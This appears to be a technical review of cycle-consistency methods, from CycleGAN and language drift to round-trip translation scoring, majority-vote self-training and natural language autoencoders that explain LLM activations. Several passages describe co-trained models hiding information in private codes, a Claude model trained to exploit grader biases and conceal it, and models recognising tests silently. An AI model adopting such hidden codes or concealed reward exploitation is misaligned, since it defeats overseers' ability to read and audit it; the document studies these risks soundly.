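Harley and colleagues try to prevent the code from developing. When G's reconstruction is wrong, training can correct F's translation or teach G to compensate for the error. Ordinary cycle training does both. Harley and colleagues update each network only when its input is real, so neither learns to compensate for the other's errors. They update F and freeze G on the trip from photograph to map and back, and do the reverse on the trip from map to photograph and back. On the first trip, back-translation instead trains only G.

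Their networks also have an extra channel for information that the target collection can't show, such as lighting, so that it doesn't have to go into the picture. Chu and colleagues had similarly suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels. But if the extra channel is unrestricted, F can copy the whole input into it, which is another useless solution.

Harley and colleagues used pairs of random numbers as inputs to test whether their training prevents this. One number belonged in the translation and the other in the extra channel. The correlation between the channel's content and the correct number was 0.695 with ordinary training and 0.998 with training on real inputs only. On faces, their method preserved expressions that CycleGAN changed, but it took about three times as many training steps. They noticed no difference between the methods on aerial photographs and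 maps.

F can still adapt to G's weaknesses when G is frozen during F's updates. Harley and colleagues call this exploitation. They leave the problem open and suspect it causes the remaining flaws in their images. Chu and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern, since they controlled a fixed G by making invisible changes to its input. However, they had trained that G alongside F, which probably made it unusually sensitive to such changes.

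### Separating what has no counterpart

Unequal collections cause another problem when the target contains things that the source lacks. Street maps show place names, but aerial photographs don't, so F has to invent names for its maps to look real. When CycleGAN converts a real map to a photograph and back, it has to recover the real names, so it hides them in the photograph.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) handles this information explicitly. When a map is translated into a photograph and back, a small network marks the internal features that have no counterpart in photographs. StegoGAN leaves these features out of the generated photograph and passes them directly to the network that rebuilds the map. It also adds faint noise to the photograph to destroy any hidden copy. During training in the other direction, F receives place-name features from a real map, so it can produce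 a realistic map without inventing names. After training, F works without these borrowed features.

For French aerial photographs, the typical pixel error fell from 27.0 with CycleGAN to 22.5 with StegoGAN. The difference was larger for brain scans. Wu and colleagues trained the models to translate between two types of scan, with tumours in 60 per cent of the target scans but none of the source scans. When the models then translated scans of healthy brains, CycleGAN produced 21.9 false tumour pixels per 10,000 and StegoGAN produced 1.1.

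Someone still has to decide what counts as having no counterpart, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is subjective. When they separated the information at an early layer of the network, the method treated rivers and highways as unmatchable too. The amount of information to set aside also needs tuning for each data set.

### Language drift

Two models can develop a private code even in text, which has no spare brightness levels, by changing how they use words. Researchers call this language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied it with a translator F from French to English and a translator G from English to German. They first trained both on human translations of talks, then trained them together on image captions. F's reward was the log-probability that G gave to the human German caption, while G received ordinary supervised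 training. The final text is in German rather than the original French, but as in a round trip, nothing checks the English in between.

The German translations improved from 16.3 to 24.5 BLEU, while the English ones fell from 27.2 to 12.4. In one case, F translated the French for "a child sitting on a rock" as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and G turned this into correct German about a child on a rock. In 35 captions whose human English version contained "child", F used "punk" 15 times. None of the training data used the word this way, so the two models must have developed the new meaning during joint training.

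Most of the improvement in German didn't require drift. When Lee and colleagues froze F and trained only G, the German reached 22.4 BLEU with the English unchanged. Training F as well raised the German score by about two points and lowered the English score by nearly 15.

They then added two terms to F's reward. A language model scored how fluent the English was, and a second model scored how well the English matched the photograph the caption described. The language model in these results was trained on Wikipedia articles.

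| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| F frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Joint training | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With photographs | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With both | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Fluency alone doesn't fix the meaning of a message. As Lee and colleagues point out, two models could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. The photographs help tie the text to its meaning, but they did little for the English without the language model, since the matching model could accept ungrammatical text. With both the photographs and the language model, Lee and colleagues found no cases like "punk". A language model trained on captions raised the English to 26.2 BLEU, close to its starting score.

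### Repeated relearning

A later method needs no photographs. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same translation game and repeated these steps:

1. Copy F and G, and train the copies together to improve the German.
2. Have the copy of F translate French captions into English.
3. Train the original F on those translations for a limited number of steps.
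4. Train the original G to work with the new F, while F stays fixed.

The idea is that a short period of imitation gives F time to learn regular patterns but not every quirk. Two results support this. In most rounds, a separate language model scored the English as more natural after imitation than before. In a simpler game with invented words, F kept less of the original language when it imitated the copy's full probabilities for too long.

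Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU but lowered the English score by 10.2, while relearning raised the German score by 12.6 and preserved the English. Lu and colleagues also tried mixing human translations into joint training. With a small weight on these, the German improved almost as much but the English drifted. Larger weights protected the English but limited the improvement in German. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), combines the two methods because training with human translations can collapse at a late stage and relearning makes the model worse at predicting human text.

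Relearning depends on the English learned during the warm start and has to continue throughout training. When Lu and colleagues stopped it, even after 60,000 steps, the English immediately began to deteriorate while the German kept improving. Rare words drifted even with relearning. In a test, the English became no better at identifying the right photograph, so the method preserved the original meanings without making them more accurate.

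Another option is to give F a partner that is already fluent in the language. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trains a weak speaker with such a listener, because a speaker and listener trained together are likely to drift from the original language.

### Drift in current language models

The experiments of 2019 and 2020 used small recurrent networks, but drift also occurs in modern language models. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents with a limited message budget worked together on a simulated emergency. When the agents could also review what had happened, those built on sufficiently capable models developed non-English languages with their own grammar. New agents could learn these languages, including some built on models too weak to invent one.

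Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study a single model that writes out its reasoning before answering and is rewarded only for a correct answer. The same model writes and uses the reasoning, which is never checked, so the setup resembles a reconstruction loop, though it isn't one. They prove that such a reward allows unlimited drift, whereas supervised training on written reasoning limits drift because the text to imitate stays fixed. In their experiments, drift was greater with the reward than with supervised training when the task was new to the model. Separate runs from the same model and data also developed different habits, so one model might be unable to follow another's reasoning even if both were trained on the same task.

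They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. This fits the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. Its developers found that discouraging the mixture lowered performance.

However, the theorem measures drift in the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time and all their errors are the same wrong answer. A model that reasons in exactly the same words but is right 99.9 per cent of the time has a drift of 0.37. At 99.9999 per cent the drift is 1.06, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that the same words must then mean something different. That is plausible if people's reasoning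 leads to the wrong answer, but less so if the model simply makes fewer slips. The theorem also doesn't determine how much a given limit reduces reward. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the terms that kept the English readable also improved the German.

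## Inverse-model scores as a measure and as a reward

People who can't read a language often check a translation by having the same software translate it back. The inverse-model score quantifies this check as the probability G assigns to the original text, given F's translation. The score works as a measure only if G neither corrects F's mistakes nor adds many of its own. Using it as a reward is more demanding, because training moves F towards whatever G scores highly, including bad translations.

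### Good returns from bad translations

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gave the phrase "tit for tat" to Babelfish, a free online translator. The Portuguese output, "melharuco para o tat", is meaningless, but Babelfish translated it back into English as "tit for tat". The system had translated the idiom literally, and translating the output back literally restored the original phrase.

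An error can also disappear because G corrects it. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example of a forward system that shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim" and a backward system that restores the full name. G presumably learned from news text which Kim is likely, so the back-translation looks perfect even though the forward translation lost information.

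Back-translation can also make a good translation look bad. Babelfish translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian that Somers considered quite acceptable, but its translation back into English was "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

Such errors can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system A translates 90 per cent of sentences correctly but recovers the original from only 60 per cent of those translations, while system B translates 70 per cent correctly and recovers the original from 90 per cent of those. If neither system recovers the original from a wrong translation, A completes 54 per cent of its round trips and B completes 63 per cent, so the worse translator gets the better score. If one backward model with 80 per cent accuracy translates both systems' output back, A scores 72 per cent and B scores 56 per cent, so A correctly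 ranks first.

### What the correlations measure

Somers tested whether these problems average out over longer texts. Five online systems translated four texts of about 100 sentences each, then translated the results back. Somers compared the BLEU score of each forward translation, measured against a human reference, with the BLEU score of the round trip, measured against the original. Across the 20 results, the correlation was −0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. With another measure of word overlap it was 0.61, which Somers still considered far too low to be useful. On two of the four texts, the system with the best forward translation ranked fourth or fifth on the round trip.

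Somers blamed the systems' habit of translating difficult sentences word for word. This produces bad German, but translating it back into English recovers much of the original vocabulary. One back-translated sentence contained the words "delighted become us that the courts it released have" and still scored about 59 BLEU.

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, trace most of the early failures to copying. They trained statistical translators, the type common before neural networks, between English and German, Czech or French. One version copied unknown words into its output, and the other dropped them. The correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 with copying and at least 0.99 without it. The ranks agreed much less well. From German to English without copying, the correlation was 1.00, but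 Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the systems, was 0.20. One or two systems with very different scores may therefore account for most of the apparent agreement.

Neural translators copied less in the same study. About 9 per cent of the words in a neural system's output matched the input, compared with 17 to 21 per cent for a statistical system, and most of the neural copies were names that needed no translation. Zhuo and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts a neural system's forward BLEU from its round-trip scores. Across language pairs, its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.94, and at 0.93 and 0.95 for two systems that they had not used to fit it. But quality varies greatly between language pairs, so predicting scores across pairs is easier than deciding which of several systems translates one pair best.

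In rankings of five systems on each of ten news-translation tasks, round-trip scores had an average correlation with forward scores of 0.58 when the trip started in the source language and 0.86 when it started in the target language. When the trip starts in the target language, the translator under test does the last translation, so its own output is compared with a real sentence. Back-translation uses the same arrangement to train its models.

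All these correlations are with other automatic scores. Moon and colleagues instead used human ratings from a 2019 translation competition. They also replaced BLEU with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, so that a harmless change of wording in the back-translation lowers the score less. For 22 English-to-German systems, with Google Translate translating the output back into English, the correlation with human ratings was 0.95, compared with 0.80 for BLEU on the same round trips. Averaged over translation from English into eight languages, the BERTScore correlation was 0.65, ranging from 0.07 for Chinese to 0.97 for Kazakh. BLEU with human references averaged 0.91. The round-trip score was most reliable where the competing systems differed widely in quality. As Moon and colleagues narrowed the comparison to the best systems, its correlation generally fell towards zero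 or below, usually less steadily than that of reference-based BLEU.

A reward has to judge individual translations, and the evidence that inverse-model scores can do this is much weaker. In the same competition, their tau-like agreement with people's preferences between translations averaged 0.27 from English and 0.12 into English. This means they matched people's preferences in about 63 and 56 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. G's random errors largely cancel in an average over thousands of sentences, but they can determine the result on a single sentence.

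*Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (Crone, Power and Weldon, 2020) found even less agreement for English to German. On 7,000 sentences, the correlation with human ratings was between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the similarity measure. It was 0.25 for English to Chinese. Copying was again one problem. When the forward system left a sentence in English, G had nothing to translate, so the similarity was perfect.

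### Round trips for frontier models

Large language models have revived round-trip evaluation because few people can check translations into dozens of languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, April 2026) introduced a benchmark called Lost in Translation. A model translates a passage out of English and back, and a second language model compares the two English versions, deducting points according to how serious each error is.

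They report a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and ratings on LMArena, a website where users choose between the answers of different models. The correlation covers only six configurations (three models, each with and without extended reasoning), so 0.94 means that the two rankings are the same except for one pair of neighbours. A random order would match at least this well about once in 120 tries, so the result is probably not luck, though the sample is small. LMArena users rate answers to all sorts of requests, not translations. The correlation therefore suggests that round trips identify models people like to use in the seven languages tested, but it doesn't establish that a particular French or Korean intermediate is accurate.

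The main benchmark is harder, sending 200 passages through eight chains of four languages and then back into English. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, kept 97 per cent of passages above the pass mark on chains of well-resourced languages and 59 per cent on the African and South American chains, where no other model exceeded 32 per cent. A low score means the passage lost its meaning somewhere, but the fault could lie in the translation into any of the four languages or back into English.

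Skorobogat and colleagues also address the old objection that G may repair a poor translation. They built a separate test from idioms, ambiguous words and other difficult cases, and models ranked in much the same order. This is weak evidence against repair, because both tests are round trips and would miss the same repairs. They also inspected translations manually, which is more relevant, and found that stronger models, when told to translate faithfully, often reproduced awkward wording on the way back instead of correcting it.

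*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026) combines round trips through 29 languages with a test of grammar. Judges from three AI providers compare the English texts, and professional annotators checked the judges. Models that translated competently were often close to chance at spotting ungrammatical sentences, and usually erred by accepting them. Linguists had chosen sentences that current models find difficult, so models may notice ordinary mistakes more easily. Still, a G that overlooks a wrong ending in Finnish will recover the English just as well from ungrammatical Finnish, and the round-trip score won't fall.

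### Changing the backward model

Moon and colleagues repeated their English-to-German comparison with eight backward systems. With BERTScore, the correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.93 and 0.96 for the six strongest, then fell to 0.86 and 0.79 for the two weakest. With BLEU, it ranged from 0.85 down to 0.51. A reasonably good G was therefore enough to rank this group of systems, as long as the metric allowed for paraphrase.

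The choice matters more when G and F have learned together. Frontull and Moser (2024), in *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation*, trained three translators between Italian and Ladin, a language of about 30,000 speakers in the Dolomites. All three were versions of the same neural model, but their synthetic training data originally came from different sources: a neural translator, a set of hand-written rules or a large language model. Against human references for Ladin to Italian, they scored within two BLEU points of one another on each of three tests. These are their BLEU scores for Ladin to Italian and back:

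| Original source of F's synthetic data | Neural version returns | Rule-based version returns | Language-model version returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural translator | 70.6 | 58.6 | 63.9 |
| Hand-written rules | 70.8 | 80.1 | 70.4 |
| Large language model | 63.7 | 57.1 | 72.3 |

Each translator scores 7 to 15 points higher when it also translates its own output back. The ranking also depends on G. The language model's translation ranks last when either of the other translators translates it back, and first when the language model does so itself. The sentences had also appeared in training, which inflates the scores, but the pattern suggests that each translator is best at reversing its own habits.

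Zhuo and colleagues use this effect to detect systems that copy. Their method, X-Check, translates each system's output back with every competitor's backward model and averages the results. They tested it on five neural systems and a statistical one that copies unknown words. Scoring each system with its own backward model identified the copier in one of four language pairs, while X-Check identified it in all four. With two copiers included, X-Check raised the correlation with true forward scores from −0.40 to 0.92. With five systems and no copiers, the correlation was 0.52 with X-Check and 0.58 without it, so the method's advantage came from exposing shortcuts that work only with a system's own backward model.

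A separate G can still repair errors, and more training can make this worse. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) tested a small language model as a back-translator for farm-machinery manuals in 24 languages. The aim was to let an engineer who reads only English check every translation. Oksanen planted errors in the translations, such as changing 30 hours to 300 or "must" to "should", and recorded whether they were still visible in the English. The table shows the percentage still visible before and after Oksanen trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer.

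| Planted error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 97% | 93% |
| Unit | 100% | 88% |
| Opposite word | 70% | 60% |
| "Must" weakened | 94% | 30% |
| Negation removed | 85% | 66% |
| All of these | 87% | 67% |

Over the same period, the standard measures of translation quality improved. In one case, the trained model translated the Estonian for "should" as "must" in a sentence about collecting used oil.

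This can happen even if G estimates probabilities perfectly. In the training data, when the English had "must", 40 per cent of the translations expressed the instruction in some other way, such as a plain imperative. Suppose that 95 per cent of instructions in the English manuals use "must" and 5 per cent use "should", and that a translation of "should" never contains an equivalent of "must". Out of 100 instructions, 38 have "must" in English but no equivalent in translation, and 5 have "should". If G restores "must" whenever the translation lacks an equivalent, it is right 38 times out of 43, or 88 per cent of the time. But G also restores "must" when somebody has weakened the instruction by mistake, which hides the error.

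Oksanen also trained the same model to read both texts and report any difference. Training raised its detection rate for planted errors from 22 to 90 per cent. The training examples included planted errors, so this checker had known errors to learn from, which the back-translator lacked. It was much less reliable on real text. Of 20 alerts about genuine Finnish translations, 19 were false, and it never detected the change when a torque in "Nm" became "N".

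### What the score leaves out

Suppose we want the French sentence y that is most probable as a translation of x. Bayes' rule gives

log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. The inverse-model score is the first term on the right. Ranking candidates by this score alone ignores log p(y), which measures how natural the French is and also helps determine the best translation.

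The omission is more serious for strings that aren't French at all. Bayes' rule doesn't determine p(x|y) when y never occurs, and G's training data contains no examples of how to treat such a string. G's score for the string therefore depends on how the network happens to generalise, and copying is easy for networks.

A language model's score can supply the missing term. It has weight w, and the inverse score has weight 1 − w. The table compares three invented candidates for one English sentence: a real translation, an untranslated copy, and "Il pleut", which is natural French but unrelated to the source.

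| Candidate | Inverse score | Language-model score | Total, w = 0.005 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translation | −2 | −10 | −2.04 | −6.00 | −9.20 |
| Copy | −0.1 | −30 | −0.25 | −15.05 | −27.01 |
| "Il pleut" | −40 | −5 | −39.83 | −22.50 | −8.50 |

When the language-model weight w is 0.005, as in the original dual-learning experiments, the copy scores well above the translation. At 0.5, where the two terms count equally as in Bayes' rule, the translation scores highest. The copy's inverse score is 1.9 higher than the translation's and its language-model score is 20 lower, so the two tie when 1.9(1 − w) = 20w, or w ≈ 0.087. A weight above about 0.88 is also harmful, because the irrelevant sentence then scores highest.

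Dual learning avoided this result in practice, presumably because its translators had already learned from human translations and F considered only its two most probable outputs, so F never proposed a copy that could be rewarded. The reward alone could not have prevented copying.

Many current methods protect the warm start with a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of F. If β is the strength of the penalty and the reward is log G(x|y), the best possible F ranks candidates by

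log F_ref(y|x) + (1/β) · log G(x|y)

Suppose the reference model gives the real translation a log-probability of −1 and the copy −8. With β = 1, the totals are −3 and −8.1, so the translation scores higher. With β = 0.1, they are −21 and −9, so the copy scores higher. The two tie at β ≈ 0.27. The reference model serves the same purpose as the language model, but it also contains some information about which French sentence goes with which English one. If it already gives an error a higher probability than the correct translation, the error will remain unless G's score is strong enough to outweigh that difference.

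### Round trips beyond translation

A program can check whether reconstructed code is correct. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) have a model describe a piece of code in English and then write new code from the description. They run tests on the new code, so it counts as correct if it behaves like the original, even if it is written differently. They found that this score correlated strongly with results on existing programming benchmarks, and it also works for software that has no human-written benchmark.

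They also compare the result with what the model achieves from an uninformative description. This matters because the surrounding code often reveals what is missing. If a model restores a function 70 per cent of the time with its own description and 60 per cent of the time with an uninformative one, the description gets credit for only 10 percentage points. But a description that quotes the code would get full credit, so the test is still a weak measure of whether the English is a good summary.

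Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, apply the idea to pictures and captions. An image generator draws a new picture from each candidate caption, and the caption whose picture most resembles the original ranks highest. For the opposite task, a captioning model describes each generated picture, and the picture whose description is closest to the original text ranks highest. They collected 866,000 ranked pairs this way and used them to train a reward model that scores an image and caption without generating anything. The reward model judged detailed captions better than existing measures did, and training on the ranked pairs improved both captioning and image generation.

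The scorers in this method are separate from the model being trained, and the method is limited by what they can do. A caption that correctly says there are seven birds gets no higher score for it if the image generator can't draw the right number. A caption may also be rewarded for mentioning details that the generator draws well, even if a reader wouldn't care about them.

Many tasks can't be reversed. If the answer to an addition problem is 8, the numbers could have been 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. *DuPO* (2025) deals with this by hiding only part of the input. Suppose a problem has 3 red balls and 5 blue ones and asks for the total. The reverse task gives the model the number of red balls and its own answer, and asks for the number of blue balls. An answer of 8 leads back to 5, while an answer of 9 leads to 6 and earns no reward. This method raised translation quality by an average of 2.13 points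 on COMET, a learned measure of quality, across 756 language directions, and raised accuracy on three difficult mathematics tests by an average of 6.4 points. Using the score only to choose among finished answers, without training, added 9.3 points.

These gains are in accuracy measured outside the loop, so the reward evidently carried useful information. But errors in the two tasks can still cancel out. A model that multiplies 5 by 3 instead of adding gets 15, and if it then divides 15 by 3, it recovers the 5 blue balls. Such matching mistakes are more likely when the same model performs both tasks than when two unrelated models do.

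### Frozen, separate and co-trained scorers

When G trains alongside F, the score can rise without any change in the translations. If G's probability for "The cat sleeps" given "Le chat dort" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the inverse score improves from −0.51 to −0.11 although the French is the same. F and G can also develop a private code, as in the invisible patterns on maps and the captions that called a child a "punk". But co-training lets G learn to handle new kinds of output, including better ones that an earlier G would have reconstructed incorrectly.

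When the scorer G is frozen, a higher average score on the same inputs has to come from a change in F. But if G is a copy of F, as in Kong and colleagues' chemistry experiments, it starts with the same quirks. F can also exploit G's weaknesses, and longer training gives F more chances to find them.

A separately trained G is less likely to share F's habits, and the Ladin experiment and X-Check suggest that it therefore scores more strictly. It may still share F's training data and repair the same errors. None of these studies compared the three arrangements as rewards under otherwise equal conditions, so the case for a separate scorer rests mainly on measurement experiments. Those experiments show that a scorer's translation quality poorly predicts how well it exposes errors. Google Translate had the highest BLEU of Moon and colleagues' backward systems, but Microsoft's system agreed slightly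 better with human ratings, and Oksanen's back-translator became worse at revealing mistakes as its translations improved.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A related method drops the backward map and rewards a model for agreeing with itself. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model answer the same mathematics question many times. The most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that reaches it earns a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the questions from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, without the answers. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent.

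Agreement can be informative because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and a model gives it in four of ten attempts and a different wrong answer in each of the other six. The most common answer, which becomes the training label, is right even though most attempts are wrong, and training makes 12 more common. But if three attempts give 12 and four give 15, training makes the model more confident in 15. The method therefore tends to reinforce whichever answer was already most common, though learning from one question can also change the answers to others.

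Training no longer penalises constant output, because the target is now the model's own output instead of real data. If a model answers "1" to every question, its answers always match and it gets the same reward as a model that solves every problem, so the constant answer is a degenerate minimum.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that training can reach this kind of solution. At first, majority rewards improved the models about as much as rewards based on the correct answers. The majority labels also became more accurate, which helped the next round of training. With longer training, accuracy suddenly collapsed because the models had learned to give consistent answers instead of correct ones.

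Later work also raised doubts about the early gains. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with several rewards and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding majority answers raised it by 27.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so much of the improvement evidently came from bringing out abilities the model already had. Models from the Llama and OLMo families often gained little or nothing from such rewards. *No Free Lunch* (2025) examined rewards for a model's confidence in its own output and found a similar rise and fall, with accuracy eventually dropping below its starting level.

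Shafayat and colleagues could delay or avoid the collapse by stopping early, training on easier questions, or using fixed majority labels from an earlier version of the model. Fixed labels rule out the constant answer, just as fixed targets rule out a constant code, but the model can still learn every mistake the earlier version made consistently.

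## Explaining a language model's activations by reconstruction

People have no reference for checking an explanation of a language model's internal activations, as they do for a translation or the answer to a math problem. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model common in this research, the list has 3,584 numbers. Later layers use these numbers to predict the next token, so the numbers contain information about the text and perhaps about what the model will write, but people can't read them directly.

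*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn activations into English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The forward map F writes an explanation of an activation, and the backward map G produces a reconstruction of the activation from the explanation alone. The team works at Anthropic and used NLAs to examine some of the company's Claude models before release.

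### The training procedure

F and G both start as copies of the target, the model under study, which stays fixed. F receives a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go, and writes an explanation of four or five short passages. G keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It takes the explanation as input, and a final linear step turns G's activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

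If x is an activation and y is the explanation that F writes for it, the loss is

L(F, G) = the average of ‖x − G(y)‖²

This is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, with every activation rescaled to length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (the average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, guessing the average gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative number.

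Each training step updates both maps. G learns by ordinary regression to predict the real activations from F's explanations. F learns by reinforcement learning, because the gradient can't pass through words, and it gets a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. In the open-model versions, training compares several explanations of the same activation. G stays fixed while it scores them but changes between steps, so the scorer is trained alongside F.

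If the explanations contained no information about the activations, G could do no better than predict the average, and the FVE would be at most 0. A high FVE therefore shows that the text contains information about the activations. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the loss does not require the text to be readable or its meaning to relate to the activation.

### Where the English comes from

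F and G train badly if they start as plain copies of the target, because F has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. F learns to write Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and G learns to produce the activation from the summary. The FVE after this stage is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

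Claude sees the passage but not the activation. One passage about Korean history broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's summary mentioned the formal style, the political events and the need to finish the title. These are reasonable guesses about what the target is processing, but Claude based them only on the text. The warm start therefore ties the explanations to English and to the subject of the passage, but not to anything the target computes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the warm start introduces unknown biases.

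A penalty then keeps F close to this starting point. It measures the KL divergence between F's current next-token probabilities and those it had just after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). If Claude's guesses were systematically wrong, the penalty would preserve both their grammar and their errors.

### Anthropic's case for the method

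The FVE of Anthropic's NLAs rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. For all three Claude models they studied, the explanations became more informative as the FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test. The team acknowledges that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore show that the NLAs improved during training, but not that they reveal anything the text doesn't.

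Since F and G are trained together, they could also hide information in the wording, as CycleGAN's networks did in faint patterns of pixels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training.

Their case studies rely on evidence from outside the reconstruction loop:

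| What the explanations suggested | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" | They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, ran both versions through G and added the difference to Claude's activation | Claude changed the rhyme about half the time |
| Claude took a user writing in English for a Russian speaker | They searched the training data | They found prompts translated into English whose replies were still in the original language |
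| Claude reported its own earlier answer, 491, instead of a tool's answer, 492 | They traced which internal features influenced the reply | The earlier answer had more influence than the tool's |

The most practical test was an auditing game. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the model that graded its answers, and to hide this. One resulting habit was adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor then had to find the underlying motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and in under 3 per cent without one. Both success rates are low. The comparison doesn't depend on G's score, because the researchers knew the right answer.

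The explanations also suggested that Claude often recognises tests without saying so. Signs of this appeared on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and on less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed about the same. The team could also make the signs more or less common by pushing Claude's activations in the corresponding direction. Something in the activations evidently distinguishes tests from real use, but Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be a belief about being tested, because a representation of artificial wording or of a benchmark's format would respond in the same way.

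### Garbled text, copying and false claims

In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE increased. This is direct evidence that the loss doesn't protect readability. With the warm start, the text remained readable, but its quality declined steadily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce an unreadable code, although they haven't seen this happen.

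The explanations also quote parts of the input word for word. F can't copy the whole input, because it writes fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. If it could, copying would work very well, much like the identity solution in an ordinary autoencoder, because G consists of the target's own layers and could compute a very similar activation from the same text.

False claims are a more serious problem. For example, an explanation from the NLA for Opus 4.6 included the name of a royal chronicle that did not appear in the passage, which was about Korean historical records. Claims about general themes are true more often than specific ones, and a claim is more reliable if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. But the rate of false claims stays roughly flat throughout training.

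This is surprising at first, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training should favour true claims. But Šekrst and Geld point out that, in the same result, deleting a false claim did more damage if the claim was related to the text. They conclude that the score rewards closeness to the subject, and that true claims do better on average because they are usually the closest. Both patterns were noisy, so G's score is weak evidence about any single claim.

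### Starting from false explanations

If the loss doesn't select true claims, the true claims that do appear may come largely from the warm start. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Zhang and Turner tested this. They used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. One started from normal summaries, and the other from false statements related to the text, which they told Claude to write. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

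They then had another Claude model judge whether the claims in each NLA's explanations were true of the text. They called the claims it judged true "plausible", because a claim can be true of the text without describing what the model is computing.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
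| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start almost caught up with the normal run in reconstruction, but more than 99 per cent of its claims remained implausible. The normal run is just as troubling, because its reconstruction improved while its share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds. Training made the false explanations slightly more plausible, but not nearly enough to make them useful.

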